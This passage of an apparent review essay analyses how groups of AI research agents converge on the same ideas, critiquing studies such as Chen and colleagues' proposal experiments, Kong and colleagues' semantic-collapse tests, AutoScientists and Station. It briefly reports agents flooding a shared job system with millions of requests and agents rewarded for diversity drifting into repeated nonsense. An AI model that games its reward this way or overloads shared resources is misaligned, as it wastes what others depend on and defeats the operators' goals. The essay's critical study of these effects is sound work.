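But the assignments that kept the other agents apart also restricted them to the projects' core code, and roughly half of the swarm's findings were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in flaws found per token, so the swarm's advantage seems to have come mostly from its freedom to search elsewhere.

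Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, but 12 of the 21 flaws that the pre-assigned agents found were also among the swarm's 266. The other nine increased the swarm's total by about 3%, and the pre-assigned agents used roughly a quarter as many tokens as the swarm. A fairer test of whether assignments reveal different flaws would give both groups the same budget and let both search all of the code.

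The swarm's agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of software flaw without being told to. The scoring rule probably encouraged this. A second report of the same flaw counted for nothing, so an agent that followed a successful teammate had to find flaws the teammate had missed. In weak-to-strong training, by contrast, an agent that copies the leading method and improves it slightly scores higher than the leader. Fitness sharing similarly reduces the reward for crowding, but it would require judging whether two ideas are the same, which is much harder than judging whether two software flaws are.

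Anthropic's other experiments suggest that identical agents don't choose different directions by default. When it asked a swarm of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself, even though they could talk to one another. They also ran into similar failures. In an early version of a game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Later versions assigned the agents to specialised teams or put one agent in charge as chief executive, but neither made much difference to the games.

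## Language-model groups that converge despite personas, larger teams and mixed models

Designers often try to widen the range of a group's ideas by giving each agent a persona, adding more agents or mixing different language models. Two large studies from 2026 tested these remedies and found that they helped less than hoped. One study attributes the narrowing of ideas to the way agents interact, but the other found the same narrowing in a model that talked only to itself.

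### Ten thousand research proposals

Chen and colleagues, whose study also provided the expert check on the Vendi score, had groups of agents write research proposals on 20 AI topics, from robotics to causal reasoning. In the usual set-up, three copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic for four rounds, then one wrote the group's proposal. Fifty separate groups worked on each topic, so each setting produced 1,000 proposals.

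The main experiment compared five kinds of group:

- **Horizontal:** three first-year PhD students.
- **Leader-led:** an experienced leader who assigns work to two collaborators.
- **Vertical:** a senior expert, a mid-career researcher and a first-year student.
- **Naive:** three agents with no distinct roles.
- **Interdisciplinary:** an AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher.

| Group | Vendi score, all topics pooled | Average Vendi score within a topic | Quality (out of 10) |
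|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 8.08 | 2.76 | 7.88 |
| Leader-led | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 |
| Vertical | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 |
| Naive | 5.57 | 3.09 or 1.66 | 7.95 |
| Interdisciplinary | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise scores pooled across all topics, on which the students were 74% more diverse than the interdisciplinary experts. They suggest that the experts politely settled on safe generalities. The prompts are a simpler explanation. Every interdisciplinary group had the same three specialists, whatever its topic, and the writer was instructed to fuse ideas from biology and medicine. Proposals on robotics and on fairness would therefore both tend towards medicine, which lowers the pooled score. "Clinical" and "biological" were among the ten most common words in these groups' titles. Within a topic, the students' lead falls to 25%.

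DeepSeek-V3 scored the quality of 60 proposals from each kind of group, and was therefore grading its own work. Chen and colleagues consider the lower quality of the students' proposals a small sacrifice for their diversity. That may be right for a swarm that can test many ideas and keep the best, but nobody carried out any of these proposals. The students' proposals also scored highest for workability and lowest for novelty, so a set of proposals can evidently be varied even if few of them are original.

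### Larger groups and other ways of talking

As groups grew from three agents to seven, effective diversity per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, almost entirely because the measure divides the average score within a topic by the number of agents. That score rose slightly, from 3.09 to 3.32, and if it hadn't changed, the ratio would still have dropped to 0.44. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that new agents increasingly repeat what others have already contributed.

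Each group wrote only one proposal, so there was little reason to expect the score to rise in proportion to group size. Each score was based on 50 proposals from 50 groups, whether the groups had three members or seven. The experiment suggests that larger groups' proposals are only slightly less predictable than those of smaller groups. It doesn't test whether seven agents running their own experiments would explore a wider range of ideas than three would.

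Chen and colleagues also varied the communication topology, the pattern of who can see whose messages. In the nominal group technique, borrowed from human brainstorming, agents write their first contributions without seeing one another's and then discuss them. In the subgroup design, the software randomly splits the agents into subgroups each round, and agents see only messages from their own subgroup. Compared with the standard discussion, the nominal group technique produced more diversity at the start, and agents in subgroups kept criticising one another's ideas for longer.

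Results in an appendix weaken the case for hiding messages. Groups of senior researchers scored 3.13 within a topic when they could read the whole conversation throughout (open discussion), compared with 2.67 when they began with blind writing. Open discussion scored higher on all 20 topics. Groups of students scored about 2.2 either way. With GPT-5.1, open discussion again scored higher than blind writing, at 2.82 compared with 2.53, and both scored higher than the standard format, at 1.66.

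Chen and colleagues conclude that blind writing and subgroups consistently increase diversity, but in their data blind writing can beat one form of discussion and lose to another. One round of blind writing may be too little, because the agents then talk for several rounds and one of them merges the results. The different starting ideas in Anthropic's August experiment faded similarly.

### Is the discussion to blame, or the model?

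Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to how the agents interact rather than to a deficiency in the model. Their best evidence comes from the leader-led groups, which scored lower within a topic than senior researchers without a leader at each of three temperatures (2.29 to 2.79, compared with 3.09 to 3.45). Collaborators used deferential openings such as "Building on..." in about 61% of leader-led sessions, and openings that signalled disagreement in fewer than 1%. In one discussion of reinforcement learning, the leader assigned one collaborator to exploration and the other to scalability. Neither proposed another direction, and the final proposal stayed within the leader's framing.

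This looks more like obedience than herding, since the prompt told collaborators to follow the leader's assignments and the leader wrote the proposal. It is still useful evidence about agent dominance, because an agent that can assign work may narrow what a group produces even if its results are no better than the others'.

Seniority alone doesn't seem to reduce diversity. In an experiment without any hierarchy, senior researchers averaged a diversity score of 3.02 within each topic and junior ones 2.89. Chen and colleagues infer that expertise reduces diversity only when it comes with authority. However, the main result, which favoured the students, pooled all the topics, so the change of measure could explain some of the reversal.

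The paper's diversity scores for the leaderless senior groups (also called naive groups) are also inconsistent. The score is 3.09 in this experiment and the temperature tests, but a comparison with mixed-model groups implies 1.66. If the lower figure were correct, adding a leader would have increased diversity. The higher figure seems more likely, because new runs at two other temperatures also scored above 3.

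The study's design suggests that the language model helped make the groups' proposals similar. The 50 groups on a topic never saw one another's work, so any similarity had to come from the topic, prompts and language model they shared. Discussion may have strengthened that similarity, because each proposal blended several agents' suggestions, and blends usually vary less than the suggestions that go into them. To measure the effect of discussion, the study would have needed to compare the groups with single copies of DeepSeek-V3 under matching prompts, and it reports no such comparison.

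The 50 groups could have had more than three ideas and still received a Vendi score of about 3. If every pair of proposals had a similarity of 0.8, close to the average in the senior groups, 50 proposals would score 3.5 even if each suggested a different experiment. The score is better for comparing sets of proposals than for counting the ideas in them.

Mixing models made the student groups substantially more diverse, which suggests that interaction alone does not explain the convergence. Groups that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had a within-topic diversity score of 3.40, 24% higher than groups that used only DeepSeek-V3, and were more diverse on 19 of the 20 topics.

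Chen and colleagues instead emphasise a smaller test on five topics, in which mixing models raised diversity by 34% in interdisciplinary groups and 15% in leader-led ones, but did not raise it in student groups. They take this as evidence that mixing works by breaking deference to authority. But this test compared 25 mixed-model proposals per topic with 50 from the single model, and a smaller set gets a lower Vendi score even if its proposals are just as different from each other. For example, if every pair of proposals has a similarity of 0.8, the score is 3.5 for 50 proposals and 3.0 for 25. The larger test is better evidence, and it somewhat supports designs such as Station's, which mixes three model families.

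### Conversations without a task

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave the agents no research task. The researchers told three copies of a model that they existed in an infinite space without rules and could do whatever they wanted. The agents exchanged messages for 1,000 rounds, with only their own past conversation in memory. The researchers ran this setup three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

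Kong and colleagues converted each block of ten rounds into an embedding and measured its distance from the first block of the same run and from the matching blocks of other runs. A distance of 0 means two embeddings point in the same direction, and larger distances mean less similar content. The conversations moved away from their starting point early and then levelled off, with an average distance from the start of only 0.19 over the last 500 rounds. Two other language models rated the similarity of 200 pairs of excerpts without seeing these distances, and their ratings largely agreed with them.

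Meanwhile, the agents' vocabulary kept growing. In the last 200 rounds they still introduced 0.70 new words per 100, about twice the rate expected from drawing words at random according to how often each appeared in the run. But new words need not bring new ideas. "Remove unreliable labels before training" and "discard dubious annotations, then fit the model" describe the same experiment with no words in common. Someone who measured diversity by vocabulary could therefore mistake a group that was repeating its ideas for one that was exploring new ones.

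"Collapse" is a strong word for some of these results. A levelling-off means that the conversations stopped moving further from where they started, not that they narrowed to a single idea. A Vendi score for short passages fell by only 3% between the first and last thirds of the runs. The narrowing was clearer in a separate analysis based on word counts, where the effective number of topics in a block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

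People discussing the same questions ranged more widely than the agents. Kong and colleagues took six questions from Reddit, gave them to groups of three agents, and compared equal amounts of text from the Reddit threads and the agents' discussions. The human discussions averaged a distance of 0.51 from their opening passage, and the agents' discussions averaged 0.37. The Reddit threads had many more participants, but a statistical adjustment for this reduced the gap only from 0.14 to 0.13. The gap in Vendi scores shrank more, by over a quarter. The adjustment can't fully correct for comparing a crowd of different people with three copies of one model.

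### Thirteen attempted remedies

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of remedy, usually with three runs of 200 rounds for each model and setting. None reliably produced broader conversations that still made sense.

Three of the remedies changed how the model generates text: a different temperature, a higher limit on message length, and a decoding method designed to avoid what the agents had already said. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made the vocabulary of the model Phi-4 36 times as large, yet the average distance of its text from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02, and the distance between runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. Much of the text at that temperature was fragments in a mixture of languages, and the embedding model presumably maps gibberish from different runs to similar embeddings. The decoding method also enlarged the vocabulary but made separate runs more alike.

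Three more changed the agents' instructions or memory. The new prompts included an instruction not to repeat earlier themes, personas based on the biographies of scholars such as Herbert Simon and Judea Pearl, and a team with an explorer, a critic and a "branch keeper" who protected minority ideas. Some prompts helped individual models, but none helped consistently. Drawing a more varied selection of past messages from memory didn't help reliably either, and removing the long-term memory made conversations less diverse. The personas mostly described a way of thinking. The assigned directions in Anthropic's April experiment suggested different work to each agent, and they preserved variety.

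Another three changed the model itself. Kong and colleagues tried versions with weaker safety training, in case it was making the agents too cautious. They also adjusted a model's internal activity to make it less sycophantic, which cut its measured tendency to comply by 58% but did not stop the convergence.

The last of these three used reinforcement learning, training the agents with rewards for messages that differed from the recent conversation, the opening rounds and the other agents' messages. The agents quickly moved far from their starting point and then repeated nonsense. The distance between runs rose because each run settled on different nonsense, and this was the study's only statistically significant improvement in that measure. A swarm that rewarded its agents for a diversity score alone would risk the same result.

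The remaining four changed the group or its surroundings: mixing models, changing the number of agents, using other software to organise the conversation, and inserting random material every 30 rounds. Larger groups used more words without consistently covering a wider range of topics. The random material made the conversations fluctuate but had no lasting effect.

The study ran each model only three times per setting, so it could have missed moderate improvements, and it tested most remedies in only one or two versions. Its results give good reason to doubt easy fixes, but they don't establish that mixed models or better prompts can never work. Chen and colleagues did find a gain from mixing models, though on a different task and with a different set of three models.

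In the test with one agent, a model that read only its own earlier messages also levelled off, so conversation between agents isn't necessary for this kind of convergence. Kong and colleagues suspect that models repeatedly strengthen themes already present in their context. In Llama 3 8B, a small model, they found that parts of the network that retrieve and repeat earlier patterns became somewhat more active as the conversation continued. That fits their explanation, but one correlation in one model isn't strong evidence for it.

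### What a closed loop leaves out

Almost everything the agents read in these conversations came from the agents themselves. A research agent that trains a model gets back a score it did not write, and a surprising score gives it a reason to change direction that more conversation could not provide. The random material is no substitute, because it has no bearing on which idea works. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether groups of models can make discoveries, and they recommend studying the effect of human input and outside data.

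Experiments don't guarantee diversity either. The Athanor agents and Anthropic's August teams tested their methods throughout and still converged. An experiment can correct only a belief that some agent chooses to test, so a shared prior can persist through hundreds of experiments if every agent takes it for granted.

### Identical choices, and models that resemble one another

Some of the clearest evidence that agents share a prior comes from those that have just started work. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 game-building agents chose the same name for their code. In another, agents wrote short stories on any subject they liked, and several of them, in several runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

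Duplicate titles are harmless, but agents that make identical choices can overload a limited resource they share. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run, it received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. A swarm whose agents share a pool of GPUs could have the same problem, even if each agent's strategy would be sensible on its own.

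Models from different companies share some of these habits. Chen and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang and colleagues and another by Wenger and Kenett, as showing that language models converge on the same range of meanings however people prompt them. This helps explain why mixing models brings only moderate gains.

The models still differ, though. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five models had written a text. Over 1,000 rounds, it gave the correct model an average probability of between 0.72 and 0.99, where guessing would give 0.20. Some models also drifted in opposite directions, with DeepSeek-V3 moving towards collectivist language and Phi-4 towards individualist language. These differences suggest that mixing models adds some diversity, although a recognisable style doesn't guarantee different research ideas.

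### Agreement in large populations

Two studies published in August 2026 examined how agreement spreads through populations of agents, and both found that group size matters. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes the first, by De Marzo and colleagues. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. Agents then took turns seeing everyone's current choices and choosing again. They had no memory of earlier rounds and were not told to agree or rewarded for agreeing. Most of the ten models tended to adopt the more popular option, and small majorities could grow until everyone agreed.

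One mathematical law described all ten models, with a single number that differed between them. De Marzo and colleagues call this number the "majority force", and the law also describes how the atoms in a magnet align. In the simplest model of a magnet, the probability of choosing option A is

P(A) = ½(1 + tanh(βm))

where *m* is A's share of the group minus B's, and β is the strength of the pull towards the majority. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so *m* is 0.2. If β is 2, the next agent chooses A with probability 0.69, which is more than A's current share. The majority therefore tends to grow, until about 98% choose A. If β is 0.5, the probability is only 0.55 and the majority tends to shrink. The tipping point is a β of 1.

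In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, stronger models could generally reach consensus in larger groups than weaker ones. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached consensus with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. This seems to conflict with Hashemi and colleagues' finding that more capable models herd less. A likely reason is that Hashemi and colleagues' agents could read the songs' lyrics, whereas De Marzo and colleagues' agents could base their choices only on those of other agents. If so, a research swarm may be most vulnerable to herding at the beginning, when agents can see which untested ideas are popular but have no results to compare.

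The other study used the "naming game", as Quadir explains in an article for City St George's, University of London. Software repeatedly pairs agents at random, and each agent picks a word from a shared pool. Both get a reward if their words match. The agents remember only their own recent encounters and don't know that they belong to a larger group. The researchers tested four models in populations ranging from two agents to a million.

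Interaction sometimes amplified a preference the agents already had, and sometimes created one among agents that were individually neutral. It could also reverse a preference. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". Individual agents from all four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her" while GPT and Llama populations converged on "his".

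Chance affected which word won in small populations, but in large ones the same word won almost every time. The population size at which this happened ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A trial with five research agents might therefore fail to predict how 500 would behave.

The result also makes it harder to diagnose convergence from reruns. If a large swarm picks the same method in every rerun, the method may be the best one, the agents may favour it individually, or their interaction may push every run towards a method that most of them would reject when working alone. Only a comparison with isolated agents would reveal the third case. The danger is smaller in research than in the naming game, because the naming game rewards agents simply for agreeing.

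### Evidence that only one agent has

A group can keep considering several ideas and still choose badly if its members don't use what each of them knows. Suppose four agents must choose between methods A and B using equally strong results. All four have seen the same three results in favour of A, and each has also seen a different result in favour of B. Each agent alone would favour A, but together they have three results for A and four for B. They will discover that B is the better choice only if they share their private results and take one another's seriously.

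Anthropic tested groups of four agents on hidden profiles, problems in which the relevant facts are split among the group's members. The agents discussed a scenario, such as a hiring or investment decision, and then voted between two options. In groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents, a majority chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of other Claude models did so in only 17% to 36%, while a group that decided by a single coin toss would be right half the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could judge the evidence once they had it.

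Human groups often fail in the same way. People discuss what everyone already knows, and those who hold facts the others lack keep quiet or stop raising them once a consensus forms. In a research swarm, software can post every score automatically, so no agent has to volunteer its results. But a score doesn't include everything an agent learned. One agent may have noticed in a training log that a rejected method failed because of a bug, and the others may never open that log.

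Telling agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter is also risky because the dissenter may be wrong or dishonest. In another Anthropic test, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Anthropic points out that making agents more trusting or more suspicious in general would fix one of these failures and worsen the other. In a research swarm, other agents can often check the dissenter's claim by rerunning the experiment.

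## AutoScientists: teams that regroup around a shared best result

A swarm can also divide itself into teams with different directions and redraw the teams when progress stops. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a system built at Harvard that does this with nine agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three analysts propose experiments, and six experiment agents run them. Every team can read the others' results, and all try to improve the same champion, the best program so far.

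### From discussion to experiment

A run follows six steps:

1. The agents read the task and the current champion, post possible directions on a forum, criticise one another's suggestions and vote on whether to keep talking.
2. Once a majority has voted to stop, one analyst writes a roster that gives each team its direction and members.
3. Analysts add proposals to their team's queue, and other agents can object before anyone spends computing time on them.
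4. An experiment agent takes a proposal, applies the change to the champion, trains the result and posts the score.
5. If the score is convincingly better, the new program becomes the champion for every team. Failed changes go into the team's registry of dead ends.
6. After about ten experiments without an improvement, the agents reopen the discussion and may merge, split or close teams.

Rules for the analysts create much of the pressure towards variety. An analyst searches the champion's code for settings that nobody has changed, and favours directions with fewer than three experiments. It makes two proposals at a time, in different directions, and at least one should be a bold change, such as altering the model's size by 10% or more. It can't return to a range that its team has already rejected without explaining what is different this time. However, after a new champion appears, at least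 one of the two proposals must build on whatever made that champion better, which works against variety.

The participating analyst who comes last alphabetically writes the roster. This ensures that only one agent writes it, but the same agent will usually do so and could leave out a direction that others wanted.

### The language-model test

In the main test, each experiment changes a program that trains a small language model for five minutes on one GPU. The score, in bits per byte, measures how badly the model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Gao and colleagues compared AutoScientists with Autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's program in which a single agent repeatedly edits the training code and keeps the changes that help.

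Starting from 0.998, AutoScientists reached about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while Autoresearch needed 65. However, AutoScientists was slower in three repeat runs. One reached 0.9777 at its 54th experiment, another improved sharply at its 43rd and finished at 0.9780, and the third had only reached 0.9795 when it stopped after 64. Autoresearch got to 0.9773 after 83 experiments, so the team's advantage was speed, and the gap was probably smaller than 34 experiments versus 65.

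The team did much better than Autoresearch when both systems started from a champion that AutoScientists had already tuned to 0.9777 and had the same list of dead ends. The team accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730. Autoresearch accepted none in 100, and its best attempt scored 0.9783. The single agent kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values. It never proposed the team's first successful change, which was to the order of a normalisation step in the model's attention layers.

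One of the seven improvements was only a recalibration of the starting champion's score, but the total gain of 0.0047 is about seven times the typical variation between reruns of the same program, so lucky scores can't explain most of it. The larger uncertainty is that each system ran only once from this champion. Regrouping also doesn't guarantee that a system will escape a plateau. When Gao and colleagues replaced Claude with OpenAI's Codex and started again from 0.998, the system reached 0.9765 at its 19th experiment and found nothing better in the next 81. Better programs existed, since the Claude agents reached 0.9730.

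A protein task gives firmer evidence for the team because each system had three runs. The agents improved an existing method for predicting how mutations affect the binding of the coronavirus spike protein. The predictions' rank correlation with laboratory measurements averaged 0.838 for AutoScientists and 0.809 for Autoresearch. Both systems learned to give the method more kinds of evidence, but only AutoScientists also found that transforming the values being predicted helped, and it did so in all three runs.

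### Removing one part at a time

Gao and colleagues ran ablations on four tasks. One was language-model training, where lower scores are better. The other three were biomedical tasks where higher scores are better: predicting whether a drug blocks hERG (a channel in heart cells), predicting communication between cells, and predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins in blood plasma.

| Task | Full system | No analysts | No feedback between agents | Fixed teams | Isolated agents |
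|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hERG blocking | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.819 | 0.807 | 0.853 |
| Cell communication | 0.924 | 0.858 | 0.908 | 0.628 | 0.435 |
| Plasma protein binding | 0.873 | 0.813 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.784 |
| Language-model training | 0.9777 | 0.9817 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 | 0.9833 |

Each removal did the most damage on a different task. Isolating the agents hurt most on cell communication, removing feedback hurt most on plasma protein binding, and removing the analysts hurt most on hERG. Fixing the teams hurt most on language-model training, where isolation was equally harmful. Gao and colleagues conclude that the parts solve different problems. For instance, regrouping should matter when the best direction changes during a run, and a shared record when agents would otherwise repeat one another's work.

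That is plausible, but the table is weaker evidence for it than it appears. Three runs of the full system on hERG scored 0.867, 0.830 and 0.862, an average of 0.853. The isolated agents also scored 0.853, so isolation had no clear effect on that task. Some of the ablations also removed more than one thing. In the language-model test, the isolated agents had no analysts, and the version without feedback couldn't hold the discussions that regroup the teams.

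The isolated agents illustrate a shared prior. Five of the six halved the amount of text processed in each training step within their first two experiments, although none could see what the others were doing. This change produced the largest single gain in one of the full runs, but the agents used about a third of their budget repeating one another's work, which a shared log would have prevented.

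### Could luck explain the gaps between team structures?

In the version with fixed teams, unlike the full system, the agents did not choose their initial teams and could never change them. Gao and colleagues ran two more versions of the language-model test to separate these effects. Agents that formed their own teams but then had to keep them scored 0.9806, compared with 0.9833 for predefined teams. Agents that started with the exact teams and hypotheses from a successful full run, but could not regroup, scored 0.9794. The full system scored 0.9777.

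The last gap of 0.0017 appears to be the benefit of regrouping during a run. Gao and colleagues note that it is more than twice the standard deviation of 0.0007, which they estimated by retraining five programs with different random seeds. But that standard deviation measures how much one program's score varies, not how much the outcome of a whole search varies. A search can also end badly because no agent happened to propose the right change in time.

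The three repeat runs of the full system are a better guide, and their final scores of 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780 fall on either side of the fixed-team score of 0.9794. Run length also matters, because the fixed-team versions had about 50 experiments, and the repeat run that finished at 0.9777 was still at 0.9796 until its 54th. Chance variation between runs could therefore explain the whole gap between 0.9794 and 0.9777. It is a much less likely explanation for the 0.0056 gap between predefined teams and the full system, and the predefined-team version found no further improvements when its run was extended to 71 experiments.

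A crew of two, with one analyst and one experiment agent, also reached 0.9777, in 51 experiments. Two agents can't form several teams with both roles, so reaching that score doesn't require dividing agents into teams. The analysts' rules and the shared log may contribute more to the score. Larger crews sometimes did worse. On a version of the spike-protein task where the agents started without an existing method, the crew of two scored 0.874, the usual crew of nine scored 0.670 and a crew of fourteen scored 0.506.

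### Varied directions, one ancestor

The teams' experiments would look varied in direction, but all of them would descend from the same champion. One successful experiment is therefore enough for a takeover, though a takeover doesn't necessarily make one agent dominant. In one full run, five of the six experiment agents contributed to the seven accepted improvements. But the group had only one lineage, so a mistake in choosing the champion affected every agent.

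Gao and colleagues call one such mistake "champion pollution": a program becomes the champion through a lucky score and distorts every later comparison. To guard against this, the system immediately accepts an improvement only if it is larger than 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of scores across repeated runs of the same program. A smaller improvement needs a second run, and both runs must beat the champion.

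Suppose the champion's recorded score equals its true average, and a proposed change does nothing. A rule that accepted any higher score would promote the change half the time. The safeguard reduces this to about 26% (2% immediately and 24% after a second run), which is still a lot of false champions.

Once a champion has a lucky score, the rule has the opposite problem of rejecting real improvements. A change that really improves the program by one σ passes about 73% of the time against an average champion, but only 26% of the time against one whose recorded score is one σ too good. The rule also repeats only experiments that look successful, so it records a good change with an unlucky first score as a failure. Zollman worried about this kind of loss, and a registry of dead ends can prolong it.

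An accurate entry in the registry can go out of date because it records how a change affected an earlier champion. In the run without analysts, three of the seven accepted improvements came from agents that tried directions another team had closed or skipped. In one case, a wider layer helped after other changes had altered how the model trained. AutoScientists lets an analyst reopen a dead end by explaining what has changed, and a new champion should count as a good reason to do so. It might be safer to also reopen the most promising entries automatically whenever the champion changes substantially.

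### Shared baselines without teams

austinbaggio (2026), in *Autoresearch_at_home*, describes a simpler design that relies on volunteers' GPUs. Each agent reads the current best result, changes the training program, runs it and publishes the outcome. Whenever an agent beats the best score, its program becomes the new baseline for every other agent. Failures go into the shared memory too, and a commenter in austinbaggio's launch thread said that agents also consider strategies that scored below the best. They can therefore borrow ideas from losing programs, though they build on the winner.

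A second-hand summary, Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights*, reports that the project grew from 13 agents to more than 80 in four days. One agent found that changing the random seed shifted results by about 0.002 bits per byte, which means many of the reported gains may have been noise. If that figure is a standard deviation, the best of 80 runs of the same program would typically score about 0.005 better than average by chance. A rule that promotes every new best score therefore becomes less reliable as the swarm grows, unless someone repeats the winning runs.

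The agents proposed more than 1,000 experiments on the order and choice of training data, but according to the summary, none were tested. Varied proposals in a forum are poor evidence of varied research if the agents use their GPU time on other experiments.

Agents can crowd around a leading result even when no rule makes them start from it. In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave 13 workers a shared record and let each build on any earlier result. The task was to set the weights of a new language model using other models, without training it. The workers' software ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 232 results that set a new best score, 194 attracted follow-up work from another account within six hours. Most of the work formed one long chain with short, abandoned branches.

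The first 18 scored results produced about 98% of the total improvement, and the next 1,106 produced the rest. After five days, Zhang and colleagues added displays of neglected branches. They told eight of the workers to look at these displays first and to prefer work outside any cluster of similar descriptions that made up more than 30% of activity. Within hours, one of these workers added a neglected part of the model to the leading chain and set a new best score.

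The eventual improvement was small, from about 1.904 to 1.899 bits per byte. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate the effect of the displays from that of the new instructions. The alarm also depended on how they defined a cluster. At the similarity threshold they chose, the largest cluster held more than a third of all activity, but at the software's default threshold it would have held about 8%.

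### Separate work, then a merger

In the Athanor campaign, the four agents could start from any model the team had saved. For the first 15.8 hours they read one another's files, but no agent built on a teammate's model. Then the operator told them that the final result would count for the whole team, and 56 seconds later one of them fetched a teammate's model. From hour 21, every new best model combined several agents' training. Of the last 32 models, 28 descended from all four agents' work.

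This ancestry is broader than a single champion's because the agents merged models by averaging their weights. Zhou and colleagues report that averaging two equally strong models from different lineages gained two to three points. Models trained by only one agent peaked at 61.7, and merging across agents raised the best score to 65.5. The early separation therefore helped by giving the team different models to combine.

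Merging helped less as the lineages became more similar. All the main models already shared one data collection, and in the last two days no step leading to the final submission added new training data. Four agents contributed to every model, but that doesn't show they were still pursuing four different ideas. To keep merging, a swarm needs to keep some lineages separate, as islands do. An alternative lineage probably also has to become nearly as strong as the main one before merging helps, and the one trained on other data never did.

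### When a shared champion speeds the search, and when it traps it

A shared champion works well when improvements add up. If three teams each find a different change worth one point, and the changes don't interfere, a shared champion gains three points while the best of three isolated teams gains one. The isolated AutoScientists agents found different improvements but had no way to combine them.

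The shared best result becomes a trap when changes depend on one another. Suppose a deeper model and a new learning schedule each lower the score by one point on their own, but together raise it by three. Teams that test one change at a time will reject both, and the rejections recorded in the registry will then discourage anyone from trying either again. More teams won't help unless one of them tests both changes together or keeps a weaker program long enough to add the second change.

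*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising agents around one shared baseline. In the parallel version, three workers each tested their own change, and a coordinator tried to combine the changes that helped. In the team version, three specialists took turns editing a single program before training it. Over 50 rounds with five-minute training runs, the parallel version found seven improvements and the team version found three.

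However, the parallel workers made narrow changes, repeatedly shrinking the same layer, from four times the model's width to three-quarters of it. The specialists changed the attention pattern, the learning schedule and the size of an embedding table in one proposal, a combined change of the sort that one-at-a-time testing misses. Their programs also broke more often. The parallel version got three or four training runs per round while the team usually got one, so the seven-to-three result doesn't show that its individual proposals were better. Shen and colleagues give examples of diversity but don't measure it.

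The choice of champion probably matters most when some basic designs are much better than others. Across 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video, *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* attributes 94% of the variation in scores to the choice of architecture and 6% to tuning within an architecture. The split depends on how many bad architectures the agents tried, but a swarm that settled on a poor architecture for this task could spend weeks tuning it with little improvement.

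Agents may get stuck partly because of their memory of how they reached the champion, rather than because of the champion itself. In *SwarmResearch*, Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026) suspect that coding agents settle on one approach because they carry a single long history of past work and have only one version of the program to edit. *Fork-and-Flush* tests a remedy for the long history. At fixed points in a run, the software makes four copies of the leading agent's files, clears the chat history, lets four agents continue separately for a while and keeps the best.

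Across 13 tasks with equal budgets, this method averaged 0.78 on a scale adjusted for each task, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.54 for the best of four shorter ones. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues also tested each half of the method alone on 11 of the tasks. Clearing the history raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, copying the agent with its history intact gave 0.57, and doing both gave 0.71. Agents can evidently start from the same program and still find something new if they don't inherit the reasoning behind it.

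The fresh agents don't reliably move away from their starting point. In one run on a shape-packing task, three of the four stayed almost where they had started. The fourth moved to a very different kind of solution, and the run finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs. On a code-breaking task, single uninterrupted runs did better on average than forked ones. The method also still ends each round with one leader and discards whatever the other three agents had begun.

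## Station: isolating newcomers and holding agents to their chosen directions

*Fork-and-Flush* gives agents a fresh start by clearing their history. Station, a research environment with no planner, instead limits each agent's lifespan and at first keeps its replacement away from the group's work. *The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) introduced this environment for tasks with a score. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) adapted it to questions without one and added rules that hold agents to the directions they choose.

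### How the group works

Station runs in ticks, and a tick passes when every agent has responded once. The 2026 version has six agents: three run on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They share a forum and an archive of papers, and can send each other private mail. A reviewing agent checks each paper before publication.

A new agent cannot read the archive or contact other agents for its first 20 ticks. It may leave after 90 ticks and must leave by 150, when Station replaces it with a new agent running the same model. The newcomer can found a lineage or inherit an existing one. If it inherits one, it receives the private notes of all its predecessors. Station also assigns the first agents general research styles, such as analytical or creative.

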